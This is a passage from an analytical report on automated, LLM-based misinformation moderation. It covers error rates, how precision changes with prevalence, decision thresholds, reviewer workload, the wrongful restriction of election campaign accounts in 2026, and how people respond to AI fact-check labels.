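That is a big improvement, but it may not carry over to real posts, because the true claims came from news outlets and official sources while an LLM wrote all the false ones. As with the Reuters articles, a model might have been picking up differences in the writing. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was given information about the tactics without a reminder that persuasive language doesn't make a claim false, it treated true claims as more suspect, but not false ones. A classifier that relies on tone during breaking news could easily flag an urgent but accurate warning.

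Search doesn't help much until there are reports to find. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes Al Jazeera's July 2025 report on mistakes Grok made when X users asked it about unfolding events. In one case, it wrongly said a transgender pilot was responsible for a helicopter crash. Examples like this show the kind of mistake to expect, but not how often it happens.

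Glauser also cites a study by Renault, Mosleh and Rand that compared Grok and Perplexity, an AI search service, with Community Notes. The two systems mostly agreed with the notes, but they rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes had marked as misleading. A platform that relied on either system alone would have missed those posts. The study dates from December 2025, so its results may not apply to later versions.

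### Other languages, images and video

In Singh and colleagues' test, Grok-4.3 with search scored 88.5 on Japanese claims about politics, compared with 86.1 for English, 83.0 for Portuguese, 82.5 for French and 80.2 for Spanish. On finance, its scores ranged from 92.5 for Japanese to 77.0 for French, although there were only 106 French claims. Each language had its own set of claims, so the Japanese ones may have been easier to check.

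All five are major languages with plenty of news online, and they were the most common ones among X's published notes. The scores don't measure how well the same models would do in Tamil or Amharic, which may have far fewer sources to search. So they don't contradict the Meta employees who said the company's software did worse outside English.

These scores are also all for text. Much misinformation is a genuine photograph with a false caption, or a video that someone has edited or generated with AI. To judge such a post, software has to work out what the picture shows and where it came from, as well as whether the words are true. According to Glauser's account of the Al Jazeera report, Grok had trouble recognising AI-generated images and videos of conflicts. A platform that wants to act automatically on video would need to test its system separately on video, because a high score on written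 claims doesn't show that the system can judge video.

### Which claims software can judge reliably

Software is most reliable on specific factual claims that good sources have already addressed. Cameron Martel, who studies misinformation at Johns Hopkins University, told Glauser that AI can be very helpful with "well debunked conspiracy theories or often repeated myths". For example, an LLM with search should have little difficulty recognising that the claim that baking soda cures cancer is false.

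A language model may have more difficulty with the post that contains a claim than with the claim itself. In Wojtczak and colleagues' study, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the student panel only 24% of the time on questions about intent and perception, including sarcasm, while individual students agreed with the panel's majority about 60% of the time. Current models are probably better at this, but the cancer study suggests that questions and personal stories are still difficult for them.

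A good model with search is right much more often than wrong on political and financial claims that are a few months old, at least when the claim is clearly stated and in a widely used language. Software isn't reliable on claims about the past few hours. It is also unreliable on half-truths, which Belanger's test left out and which even fact-checkers rate inconsistently.

A platform could let software act only on the claims it judges well, but a model's confidence is only partly useful for identifying those claims. In Wojtczak and colleagues' study, the models' confidence correlated with their accuracy at 0.72 on questions about a post's content, but at only 0.33 on questions about intent, where the models were often confident and wrong.

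Prompting a model to report its knowledge for judging each claim may work better. Guo and colleagues did this with GPT-4o-mini. Where it reported some general knowledge of the topic, it rated true claims 1.27 points higher than false ones on a seven-point scale. Where it reported no factual basis, the difference was only 0.28 points. A platform could use such reports to decide which claims to send to a person, but it would first have to check that the reports are equally informative in newer models and on claims that people wrote.

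## What an error rate means across millions of posts

In Pessianzadeh and colleagues' test, GPT-4o caught 98.1% of the cancer misinformation and wrongly flagged 17.1% of the acceptable posts. On a platform where one post in a hundred is misinformation, nearly 19 of every 20 posts flagged by a classifier with those rates would be acceptable, because acceptable posts outnumber misinformation 99 to 1.

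Let p be the prevalence of misinformation, r the recall, and f the false-positive rate, meaning the share of acceptable posts that the classifier wrongly flags. Out of all the posts screened, a share pr is misinformation that the classifier flags, and a share (1 − p)f is acceptable content that it flags. Dividing the first share by the sum of the two gives:

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

A million posts at 1% prevalence include 10,000 that are misinformation and 990,000 that are acceptable. With r = 0.981 and f = 0.171, the classifier flags 9,810 false posts and 169,290 acceptable ones. The same classifier does much better where misinformation is more common:

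| Prevalence | False posts flagged | Acceptable posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,810 | 169,290 | 5.5% |
| 10% | 98,100 | 153,900 | 39% |
| 50% | 490,500 | 85,500 | 85% |

When misinformation is rare, lowering the false-positive rate matters far more than raising recall. At 1% prevalence, perfect recall would add only 190 correct flags, while halving the false-positive rate would remove about 85,000 wrong ones.

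These estimates apply only if the rates carry over from the study's sample, and f probably doesn't, because many of the acceptable posts in that sample were unusually difficult to classify. GPT-4o flagged only 2.19% of the study's other posts. If 1% of those posts were misinformation and recall stayed the same, f was about 1.2% and precision was about 45%, much better than 5.5%. More than half the flagged posts would still be acceptable.

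### How common misinformation is

The latest comparison across platforms is Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026). The researchers collected about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Fact-checkers labelled a sample of 500 posts per platform in each country. The last column below shows the precision the example classifier would have at each prevalence.

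| Platform | Misinformation | Including borderline and abusive posts | Precision in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0% | 43.2% | 66% |
| Facebook | 14.9% | 33.6% | 50% |
| YouTube | 12.3% | 27.0% | 45% |
| X | 10.6% | 31.8% | 40% |
| Instagram | 7.7% | 16.2% | 32% |
| LinkedIn | 1.0% | 4.1% | 5.5% |

Borderline posts support a misleading story without making a false claim. A platform that counted them as misinformation would be looking for a much larger and vaguer category.

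The figure of a quarter applies to a selected sample of posts, not to everything on TikTok. The researchers searched for posts about the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics, and half their keywords were ambiguous or typical of misinformation. They also left entertainment and other irrelevant posts out of the calculation. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026) shows how much leaving posts out matters, using the same project's labels from spring 2025. Misinformation made up 20.1% of TikTok posts when the total included only misinformation, credible posts and unverifiable posts such as opinions, but 11.2% when it included every post the fact-checkers had labelled. Even the 11.2% comes from keyword searches, so the share of all TikTok posts is probably lower still.

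The samples also favoured posts with many views, so the percentages reflect what people see rather than what they post. The prevalence would be different for a classifier that checks every new post once, and nobody outside the platforms has the data to calculate it.

The choice of keywords adds further uncertainty. For TikTok in spring 2025, Amarasinghe and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for prevalence was 17.9% to 22.6% when they considered only sample size, but 12.6% to 25.5% when they allowed for different keywords. Prevalence also varied by language, from 43.1% of the French TikTok posts to 7.6% of the Polish ones, so a company that uses one threshold everywhere could get very different precision from one market to another.

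Health accounted for 42.8% of the misinformation that Science Feedback found in October, the war in Ukraine for about 23%, national politics for 12%, migration for 7.7% and climate for 6.4%. These are shares of the misinformation, so they don't show what proportion of health posts are false.

### Three ways to raise precision

A platform can raise the threshold to flag fewer acceptable posts, but in practice recall would fall too. To reach 90% precision at 1% prevalence without losing any recall, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one acceptable post in 900, instead of one in six. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts the share of acceptable posts wrongly flagged to 0.1% and recall to 50%. The classifier then flags 5,000 false posts and 990 acceptable ones, which is about 83% precision, but it misses 5,000 false posts instead of 190. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through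 Threshold Optimization* (2022), which is about content moderation in general, suggests using human moderators' precision as the minimum for automated decisions, then maximizing recall at that level.

Platforms can achieve high precision when enforcing their rules in general. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), about 91% of its enforcement actions on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct at the end of the first half of 2026. These figures cover decisions by both people and software, and Meta doesn't give a separate figure for misinformation. As Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains, the company calculates precision by having people recheck a sample of the content it acted on, so the figures don't measure recall.

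Meta has also described its mistakes as a share of everything posted, which makes them look much smaller. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people produced that quarter. If there were 200 billion items, 0.1% would be 200 million. Error rates can also change suddenly. A bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of false positives, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

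Screening only posts that users have reported or that are spreading fast also raises precision. Suppose 50,000 of the million posts qualify and 10% of those are misinformation. The classifier flags 4,905 false posts and 7,695 acceptable ones. Precision rises to 39%, and wrong flags fall by more than 95%. But half the misinformation is outside the screened group, so the system catches only 49% of it, and posts that qualify by spreading fast have already reached many people. Precision may also rise less than this on a platform where f is normally low, because people tend to report acceptable posts that look suspicious, and the classifier may wrongly flag the same posts.

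*QUEST* (2021) describes a simulated moderation system that periodically checked posts and sent some to reviewers based on each post's content type, views so far and classifier score.

The third remedy is to act only when two models both flag a post. If two models with the example's rates made their mistakes independently, both would flag 2.9% of acceptable posts (0.171 × 0.171) and 96.2% of false ones. At 1% prevalence, that would be 28,949 acceptable posts and 9,624 false ones, so precision would rise to about 25%. The platform would have to run two models and would miss about twice as many false posts, 376 instead of 190.

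Real models' mistakes are correlated. When Pessianzadeh and colleagues required GPT-4o and Gemini 3.0 Flash to agree, the pair still flagged 15.8% of the acceptable test posts. At 1% prevalence, that gives a precision of 5.9%, barely better than one model alone.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake. For false positives, it is:

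shared rate = f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂))

Here f₁ and f₂ are the two models' false-positive rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. The results for GPT-4o and Gemini imply a correlation of about 0.92, which is probably too high for ordinary posts because of how the researchers chose their sample. Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 between the answers of pairs of open models, although they studied models accepting false claims rather than rejecting true ones. A correlation of 0.25 would give a precision of about 13% in the example.

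Errors overlap partly because models learn from similar text and have trouble with the same posts. For instance, a warning that quotes a false claim contains the claim's words, so several models may mistake it for misinformation. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them, so a platform that picks the two most accurate models may get two that make many of the same mistakes.

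Choosing models from different families doesn't help much either. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' comparisons, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

Combining models can reduce precision, the share of flagged items that are flagged correctly. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble, which merges the results of several detectors. The ensemble's false-positive rate was 9.4 times higher. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 57% of the images flagged by the single detector would be AI-generated, compared with 13% for the ensemble.

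### How sure the software should be before it acts

Precision describes a whole group of flagged posts, but a platform has to decide about each one. Let q be the probability that a particular post is misinformation. Acting on the post has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false positive. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of q × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a false negative. Acting is cheaper when:

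q > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

This is a simple case of a rule that *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives for any decision with two possible errors. The simple case assumes that correct decisions carry no penalty.

The threshold depends on the action. Suppose that wrongly labelling an acceptable post does 1 unit of harm, and failing to label a false one allows 2 units that the label would have prevented. The platform should then label a post when the probability that it is false is above 1/3. If wrongly removing a post does 16 units of harm and failing to remove a false one allows 4, the threshold for removal is 16/20, or 0.80.

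If the platform can either label or remove a post, it should remove the post only when q is above about 0.88. Between 0.80 and 0.88, removal is better than doing nothing but worse than labelling. These harm values are invented, and real ones are much harder to estimate.

A threshold of 0.33 means labelling some posts that are probably acceptable. That can be reasonable if the label only suggests checking the claim, but a label reading "false" would do more harm if wrong, so it would need a higher threshold. In a similar example from Elkan, a bank can reasonably refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

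Under this rule, acting on every flag in the example would be justified only if a false negative did more than about 17 times as much harm as a false positive. This is because, at 1% prevalence, there are about 17 wrong flags for each correct one.

The rule works only if the classifier's score is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of posts scored 0.8 are false. If only 30% of them are false, removing ten would cause 112 units of harm by taking down seven acceptable posts and prevent 12 units by taking down the other three.

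A score that was calibrated on one collection of posts can be badly wrong on another with a different prevalence. About 95% of the claims in the dataset that Domínguez Hernández and colleagues studied are labelled misinformation. Imagine a model that is perfectly calibrated on posts with that prevalence and gives a post a score of 0.99. Elkan shows how to correct a probability when only the prevalence changes, which is easiest to do with odds:

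1. A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 that the post is misinformation.
2. At 95% prevalence, the odds were already 19 to 1 before the model examined the post, so the post's content made them about 5.2 times higher.
3. At 1% prevalence, the starting odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 5.2 gives 1 to 19, or a probability of 5%.

A post that seemed almost certain to be false is therefore probably acceptable. The correction assumes that false posts in both collections resemble each other, and that acceptable ones do too. That is unlikely when one collection consists of claims that fact-checkers chose and the other is everything people post, so a platform has to check calibration by having people label a sample of its recent posts. This takes a lot of labelling when misinformation is rare. If 1% of posts are false, a random sample of 1,000 includes only about ten false ones.

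### How many reviewers the flags would need

Sending every flagged post to a person avoids automatic mistakes but creates a large workload for reviewers. If a reviewer makes 200 decisions a day, the 179,100 flags in the example take about 900 reviewer-days. Each reviewer would find about 11 false posts a day among the 200.

That workload comes from one million posts. Steel and colleagues estimate that TikTok users create about 269 million a day, so at the same rates the platform would need about 240,000 reviewers working every day. If the classifier flagged only 2.19% of posts, as GPT-4o did on the larger set of cancer posts, TikTok would still need nearly 30,000 reviewers.

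*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites 2023 figures of 60 billion Facebook posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. If each made 200 decisions a day, those reviewers could have looked at about 0.15% of posts, and they had to deal with every kind of rule-breaking. When more flags arrive than reviewers can handle, the queue grows and flagged posts stay up, or stay hidden, for longer.

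Lykouris and Weng argue that the usual pair of fixed thresholds wastes reviewers' time, because the thresholds stay the same whether the queue is empty or full. They propose sending a post to a reviewer only if the expected harm of leaving the decision to software exceeds the harm of delaying other reviews. In their simulations this worked substantially better than methods that ignored the queue, though they assumed reviewers always judge posts correctly.

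*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a study of environmental monitoring, drops that assumption. Its rule sends a case to a person only when the expected cost of the automatic decision exceeds the cost of the review plus the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes. Take the removal costs above, and suppose that a review costs 0.5 units and reviewers are right 90% of the time. If a post has a 60% chance of being false, the software's best choice is to leave it up, at an expected cost of 2.4 units. Review would cost 1.4 units, including the reviewer's expected mistakes, so the post should go to a reviewer. If the chance is 5%, leaving the post up costs 0.2 units and review costs 2.0, mainly because the reviewer might wrongly remove it. Most of the 179,100 flagged posts would be closer to the 5% case, so with these costs the platform should leave them up without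 review.

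## What wrong decisions cost

Nobody has measured the harm from wrong decisions well enough to put real values into the threshold formula. But platform records, recent elections and experiments give some idea of what each kind of mistake does and how much of the damage a platform can undo.

A false positive harms readers as well as the person who posted. If software takes down a doctor's warning that baking soda doesn't cure cancer, her patients lose the warning, while the claim she was answering may stay up.

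### The switch to automation in 2020

When Covid-19 lockdowns began in 2020, many moderators couldn't work from their offices, just as misinformation was increasing. Facebook, Twitter and YouTube let software make more decisions without human review. According to CDEI, the companies acknowledged that this would probably produce more false positives, but the alternative was to risk missing more harmful content.

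YouTube's takedowns doubled, and it reinstated the videos in more than half of appeals, compared with about a quarter in normal times. If the same share of people appealed as before, about four times as many videos must have been reinstated. These figures cover YouTube's removals in general, not just misinformation, and they aren't error rates. People mostly appeal when they think they have done nothing wrong, so the error rate across all removals may have been below half. But the figures also leave out wrongly removed videos whose owners never appealed.

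For misinformation, the platforms at CDEI's forum said only that software had wrongly marked substantially more content. Participants thought it was easier to train software to recognise conspiracy theories about 5G mobile networks, which tend to repeat the same key words, than to recognise false health cures, which can look much like proven ones.

Facebook also stopped letting users request an official review, because it didn't have enough staff. Users could only give feedback, which led Facebook to reverse more decisions. People therefore had less chance of getting a mistake corrected just when software was making more of them.

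The return to human review was only partial. Facebook, TikTok and YouTube all said that people would remain at the core of moderation, but in April 2021 YouTube still relied more on automated decisions in some regions than it had before. Meta has since replaced many of its reviewers with LLMs. The 2020 classifiers were an older type, so the episode is weak evidence about current error rates, though it is better evidence of what can happen when a company loses its reviewers faster than it can test their replacement.

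### Three campaigns restricted in autumn 2026

In October 2026, Meta's systems restricted a protest movement, an American Senate candidate and the president of Brazil, all during election campaigns. Meta blamed system errors each time, according to Wallace (2026) in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*.

The No Kings coalition, which organises protests in the United States, held a national day of action on 17 October to encourage early voting. Its Instagram account went down for about 90 minutes from about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, at the height of the events. The administrators couldn't get back into it for several hours after that.

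Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day it said its security systems had detected someone using a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to read profiles and posts. Bloomberg's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026) also attributes the suspension to this "reading" activity. Meta's spokesman apologised and said the rapid requests had looked like bot traffic. The software had therefore reacted to how someone was using the account, not to whether its posts were true. The coalition replied that the explanation didn't "add up" and that it had received reports that other posts about No Kings and early voting were hard to find.

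Ten days later, a week before the election, Instagram suspended "Latinos Con Angie", a page that Angie Nixon's Senate campaign in Florida had set up to reach Latino voters. The campaign was posting from a rally at the time. Carbonaro (2026) reports in *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* that the notice cited Meta's rules on "account integrity". An activist group said the page was down for "well over an hour", and it was back by early the next morning. The cause of the suspension is less clear than in the No Kings case, but Instagram did not accuse the campaign in its notice of posting anything false.

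The Brazilian case involved more faults and lasted longer. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva was running against Senator Flávio Bolsonaro in a runoff on 25 October. On 10 October his campaign complained to Brazil's electoral court that Meta was favouring his opponent. His party said that some of his posts had no share button, reached fewer people or played without sound, according to Reuters' *Meta employees said Lula’s accounts were hindered during Brazil election, Folha reports* (2026). Dias (2026), in *Novos documentos internos da Meta registram falhas no perfil de Lula*, describes internal Meta records of several separate faults:

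- **Search.** Instagram needed at least five matching characters to find a candidate's account, so a search for "Lula" didn't bring up his profile properly. Meta identified the problem between 6 and 10 October, but an employee reported it again on 20 October.
- **Shared videos.** When people shared Lula's videos in Instagram Stories, the software cut them to six seconds. Meta recorded this on 16 October, and the videos were working again when journalists tested them for an article published on 23 October.
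- **Comments.** Between 15 and 19 October, employees investigated faults in how Instagram ordered comments on Lula's posts and displayed pinned ones.

The Oversight Board (2026) said that Meta had also enforced its fraud policies too strictly against Lula's advertising accounts and that the case should have gone to expert reviewers. Meta admitted to a one-hour shutdown of advertising, but said that about 70% of the measures on Lula's accounts followed court orders, according to Morales (2026), in *Meta Admits Lula Glitches, Denies Bias*. Savarese (2026), in *Meta denies accusation of anti-Lula political bias in Brazil*, reports that, according to Meta, another fault froze the view counts on Instagram videos in more than 100 countries.

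The explanations for the three cases concern bot detection, account integrity, fraud and ordinary software faults, not misinformation rules, so the cases don't show how often a misinformation classifier makes mistakes. They are more useful as evidence of the harm a wrongful restriction does, since a campaign whose account disappears during a rally loses the same audience whatever rule the software applied.

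Even that harm is hard to measure. The restrictions didn't stop Lula from winning the runoff, with 51.8% of the valid votes, but nobody knows how many voters any of the three campaigns failed to reach. In the Oversight Board's judgement, wrongly removing political speech before an election risks "an irreversible chill on political participation", though the board didn't measure this effect.

Meta responded in Brazil by telling the electoral court that a person would now review any automatic block on a presidential campaign's advertising account within two hours, according to Savarese (2026), in *Meta tells Brazil's electoral court it treats Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro equally*. Two hours is longer than the No Kings account was offline, but much shorter than the two-week search problem. A company could give a few campaigns this protection, but it couldn't offer it to everyone who posts about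 an election.

### Who bears the errors

The five-character search rule did not mention any party, but it was a problem for Lula, who is known by a four-letter name. When journalists tested the search, it found Flávio Bolsonaro but not Lula. Software can therefore harm one side without anyone intending it, and it may be hard to convince that side that the harm was unintentional.

The evidence of political bias is suggestive at best. Several of the faults described in Dias's documents affected Lula's profile but not Bolsonaro's, and Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that such differences undermined Meta's claim that technical errors were to blame. The two American cases also involved opponents of the Trump administration. But three cases that reached the news aren't a representative sample. Bolsonaro's campaign later said that Meta had treated it unfairly too, and the Oversight Board's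 other examples of wrongly removed political speech concern regional elections in Iraqi Kurdistan, a slogan from Iranian protests and a satirical image of the Democrats Kamala Harris and Tim Walz.

Comparing the share of each group's acceptable posts that the software wrongly flags is a fairer test than counting removals, because one group may post more misinformation than another. Even when that share is equal, one group's flags may be wrong much more often. Suppose that 1% of one party's posts and 10% of the other's are misinformation, and that the classifier from the cancer study wrongly flags the same share of acceptable posts from both. Only 5.5% of the flags on the first party's posts would be correct, compared with 39% of those on the second's. The first party's supporters would find that nearly every flag they received was wrong, and could easily conclude that the software was biased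 against them.

To run this test, the company needs people to label a sample of posts from each group, including posts the software let through. Meta's published precision figures combine all its enforcement, so outsiders can't tell from them whether one party or language group suffers more mistakes.

The case for expecting unequal errors is stronger between languages, because language technology is less advanced in some of them. CDEI warns that software may therefore miss more misinformation in those languages and wrongly flag more legitimate posts. People who use them may then see more false posts and have more of their own posts wrongly removed. Several participants in CDEI's forum added that platforms understood too little about politics and culture in low-income countries. These countries also tend to have fewer fact-checkers to correct the software, and small local news outlets can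 struggle to get platforms to treat them as trusted sources.

A translation error could reverse a post's meaning, and a classifier that worked from the translation would then judge a claim the post did not make. According to Wallace, the Lula campaign complained that Meta's automatic translation had turned "Flávio futuro presidiário!!", which calls Bolsonaro a future prisoner, into "Flávio future president!!"

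CDEI's report contains no error rates by language, and its participants were speaking in 2021 about older systems. Complaints from Meta's employees suggest that problems remain outside English, but nobody has published figures showing how large they are on any major platform.

### What AI fact-checks do to belief

A wrong label may do harm even though it leaves the post up. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 2,159 Americans. Everyone saw the same 40 real political headlines, half true and half false, with equal numbers favouring each party. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it.

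The researchers randomly assigned people within each group to one of four conditions. A control group saw only the headlines, and another group also saw fact-checks by people. A third group always saw a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5, and a fourth could click to see it. ChatGPT was good at recognising false headlines but poor at confirming true ones:

| | Judged true | Unsure | Judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
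| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

The researchers measured discernment, the percentage of true headlines that people believed minus the percentage of false headlines they believed. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points. When people always saw ChatGPT's fact-checks, discernment fell by 4.5 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 0.9, so these fact-checks may have had no overall effect.

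Particular verdicts did clearer harm. People who saw ChatGPT wrongly label a true headline false were 12.8 points less likely to believe it than the control group. When ChatGPT gave an uncertain verdict on a false headline, belief in it rose by 9.1 points. Belief in the 18 false headlines that ChatGPT correctly labelled false did not fall significantly. People became more willing to share true headlines that ChatGPT had confirmed, but also false ones on which its verdict was uncertain.

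These results depend on very few headlines: four true ones judged false and two false ones judged unsure. The model is several generations old and had no search. A current model would probably confirm many more true headlines, which could matter a great deal because human fact-checks worked mainly by increasing belief in true headlines. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people react to a wrong or unsure verdict than of how often a model would give one today.

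The experiment also favoured the software, because half of its headlines were false. If only 1% of posts were false, the same error rates would mean that the software wrongly marked 22 true posts as false for every false post it caught.

Some readers may take the label "unverified" to mean that a claim could well be true. This is awkward for platforms, because the label seems accurate for a claim that nobody can yet settle. A platform would need to test the wording before using such labels on breaking news.

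### Do people listen to a machine's warning?

Hegemann (2025) reports a more encouraging result in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*. She showed 1,450 American Republicans a simulated social media feed with fictional posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. She randomly varied whether a post had a fact-checking label and whether the label came from AI, independent fact-checkers or Community Notes.

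Labels reduced engagement with false posts by 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5%, and helped people distinguish true statements from false ones. AI labels worked best, while labels from independent fact-checkers didn't reliably change what people did. Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased than the alternatives. By contrast, a 2020 study she cites found that AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false information. People have become much more familiar with AI since then, which may explain the change.

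The two experiments are compatible because they tested different things. Hegemann measured reactions, reposts and comments, and people can comment on a post because they disbelieve it. She also studied how people respond to labels separately from how accurate AI fact-checks are in practice. DeVerna and colleagues used a model's actual verdicts, including the wrong ones. If people trust AI labels more than other kinds, a wrong AI label could also mislead them more.

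The reason given with a warning matters too. In *Effects of Automated Misinformation Warning Labels*, Lim and Perrault (2024) showed 200 Americans false political posts and told them that a computer program had checked the posts. With the label "This post may be false", the share of posts people wanted to comment on fell from 25% to 20%. The share they wanted to pass on fell from 3.8% to 2.5%, which the paper's abstract presents as an effect but which could easily have been chance. Likes didn't fall.

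Lim and Perrault then tried labels that gave a reason. One was a warning that the post was spreading widely and quickly through many shares. People wanted to share 7.5% of the posts with this label, three times as many as with the plain warning, and they were keener to share posts that suited their own party. They may have read the warning as a sign that the post was popular. If a classifier relies on patterns of spread, accurately explaining its decision to users could therefore help the post spread further.

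Warning labels on some posts can also make people more likely to believe the rest. CDEI cites work by Pennycook and others on this "implied truth" effect, in which people assume that somebody has checked the unlabelled posts. Thwaites and Watkins worry about people holding true beliefs for this poor reason. The effect is more obviously harmful for false beliefs, since a false post that the classifier misses may seem more credible than it would on a platform with no labels.

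### The cost of misinformation that stays up

Misinformation that a classifier misses can do severe harm. CDEI says that false claims during the pandemic led people to use dangerous cures, helped the virus spread and slowed vaccine uptake, and that these effects contributed, directly or indirectly, to many deaths. It doesn't estimate how many. The effect of a single post is extremely hard to isolate, because people who refused a vaccine after reading a false post might have refused it anyway.

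Facebook had evidence at the time that it was missing many comments that expressed hesitancy about vaccines. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on leaked company documents, including an assessment that described Facebook's ability to detect these comments as "bad in English, and basically non-existent elsewhere". Not every such comment is misinformation, since someone who writes that they are nervous about side effects hasn't said anything false. But software that can't find these comments in most languages can't pick out the false ones.

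The assessment was about comments, which appear under posts from health authorities as well as those from anti-vaccine groups. A platform could check every post about vaccines and still show readers many false replies under accurate advice.

Some false content stays up even though platforms could easily find it. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, attributed 65% of the anti-vaccine content it examined on Facebook and Twitter in February and March 2021 to a small group of prominent activists. It called them the "disinformation dozen" and wanted platforms to ban them. Critics replied that bans can drive people to less visible platforms and radicalise them further. A better classifier wouldn't resolve that dispute, because the accounts had already been identified.

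Classifiers that screen public posts can't catch false claims in private messages. CDEI mentions that researchers linked false claims shared on WhatsApp in some Orthodox Jewish communities in New York to local outbreaks of Covid-19. It would be wrong to blame harm like this on caution about removing posts on Facebook or X, since removing more posts there wouldn't have stopped the messages.

In the threshold formula, the cost of a false negative is the harm that acting on the post would have prevented, which is often less than all the harm the post does. TikTok found that labelling unsubstantiated videos reduced sharing by 24%, so when its software fails to label one, the cost is roughly a quarter of the video's shares, plus any credibility it gains from having no label. Facebook has claimed that hiding a post behind a click-through warning can reduce views by up to 95%, so the cost of missing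 a post would be higher there. Both figures come from the companies themselves.

Platforms also make both kinds of error at once. In the same weeks that Meta was wrongly restricting Lula's advertising accounts, researchers at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro reported that it had allowed at least 1,613 irregular political advertisements between July and September. According to Savarese, these had 171 million views and earned about two million reais, or $400,000. The researchers objected to who had paid for the advertisements, because only parties, candidates and coalitions may buy electoral advertising in Brazil, so the finding isn't evidence that the advertisements made false claims. But it does show that a company can wrongly restrict some accounts and still miss many violations elsewhere. Meta could have reduced both kinds of error by checking buyers more carefully, without having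 to trade one for the other.

Wrongful removals are also more visible than misses. A politician whose page disappears will quickly complain. Someone who puts off cancer treatment because of a false post may never learn that it was false or that a platform failed to catch it. News reports are therefore likely to cover more wrongful removals than misses, and a company that responded mainly to complaints would become too lenient.

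### Comparing labels, demotion, removal and bans

The cost of a false positive depends on what the platform does to the post, and reversing the decision never restores everything:

| Action | Cost when the post was acceptable | What reversal restores | What it can't restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Readers doubt a true claim | The unlabelled post, for new readers | The trust of people who saw the label and don't return |
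| Demotion | Fewer people see the post | Its normal ranking | The audience it would have had |
| Removal | Nobody can see the post | The post itself | Its audience and any discussion while it was down |
| Account ban | The user loses every post and can't reply | The account | Everything the user needed to say in the meantime |

A wrong label is usually the least harmful mistake, because people can still read the post. The label is also public, so readers may notice the mistake, and they or the author can dispute it. The exception is a label that damages someone's reputation. A newspaper, for example, might rather have an article demoted for an hour than labelled "false".

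A wrong demotion is harder to correct than a wrong removal because, as CDEI points out, platforms generally don't tell users when they have demoted a post. An author who sees few reactions may think that nobody was interested, and can't contest a decision she doesn't know about. Although demotion seems milder, a wrong one could therefore last for months and do more damage in total than a removal that the platform reverses the same day.

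Removal at least tends to be noticeable. But posts on X get most of their audience within a day, so a post that the platform restores the next day may have missed most of its audience. The platform could recommend the post again, although that wouldn't help if it advertised an event that had finished.

A mistaken ban is the most serious error because it also affects posts that nobody has questioned. It can stop the user from telling followers what has happened, as it would have done to the No Kings organisers if they hadn't also had accounts elsewhere. Instagram's notice gave Nixon's campaign until 25 April 2027 to appeal, nearly six months after the election, when a restored account would have been of little use to the campaign.

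Timing can matter more than the type of action. Delaying an accurate post about tax allowances by a day does almost no harm, but delaying one about polling stations by a day on the eve of an election makes it worthless.

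## Whether human review corrects the machine

Meta has promised that a person will review automatic blocks on Brazilian presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. This protects the campaigns only if the reviewer notices when the software is wrong. Reviewers can miss its mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly.

### When people and AI do better together

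*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI system did a task, both separately and together. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

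These differences are in Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the results. Researchers usually call a g of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The gain over people alone was 0.64, and the loss compared with the better of the two was 0.23.

The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better alone, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe found both patterns using the same AI accuracy and the same pool of participants:

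| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
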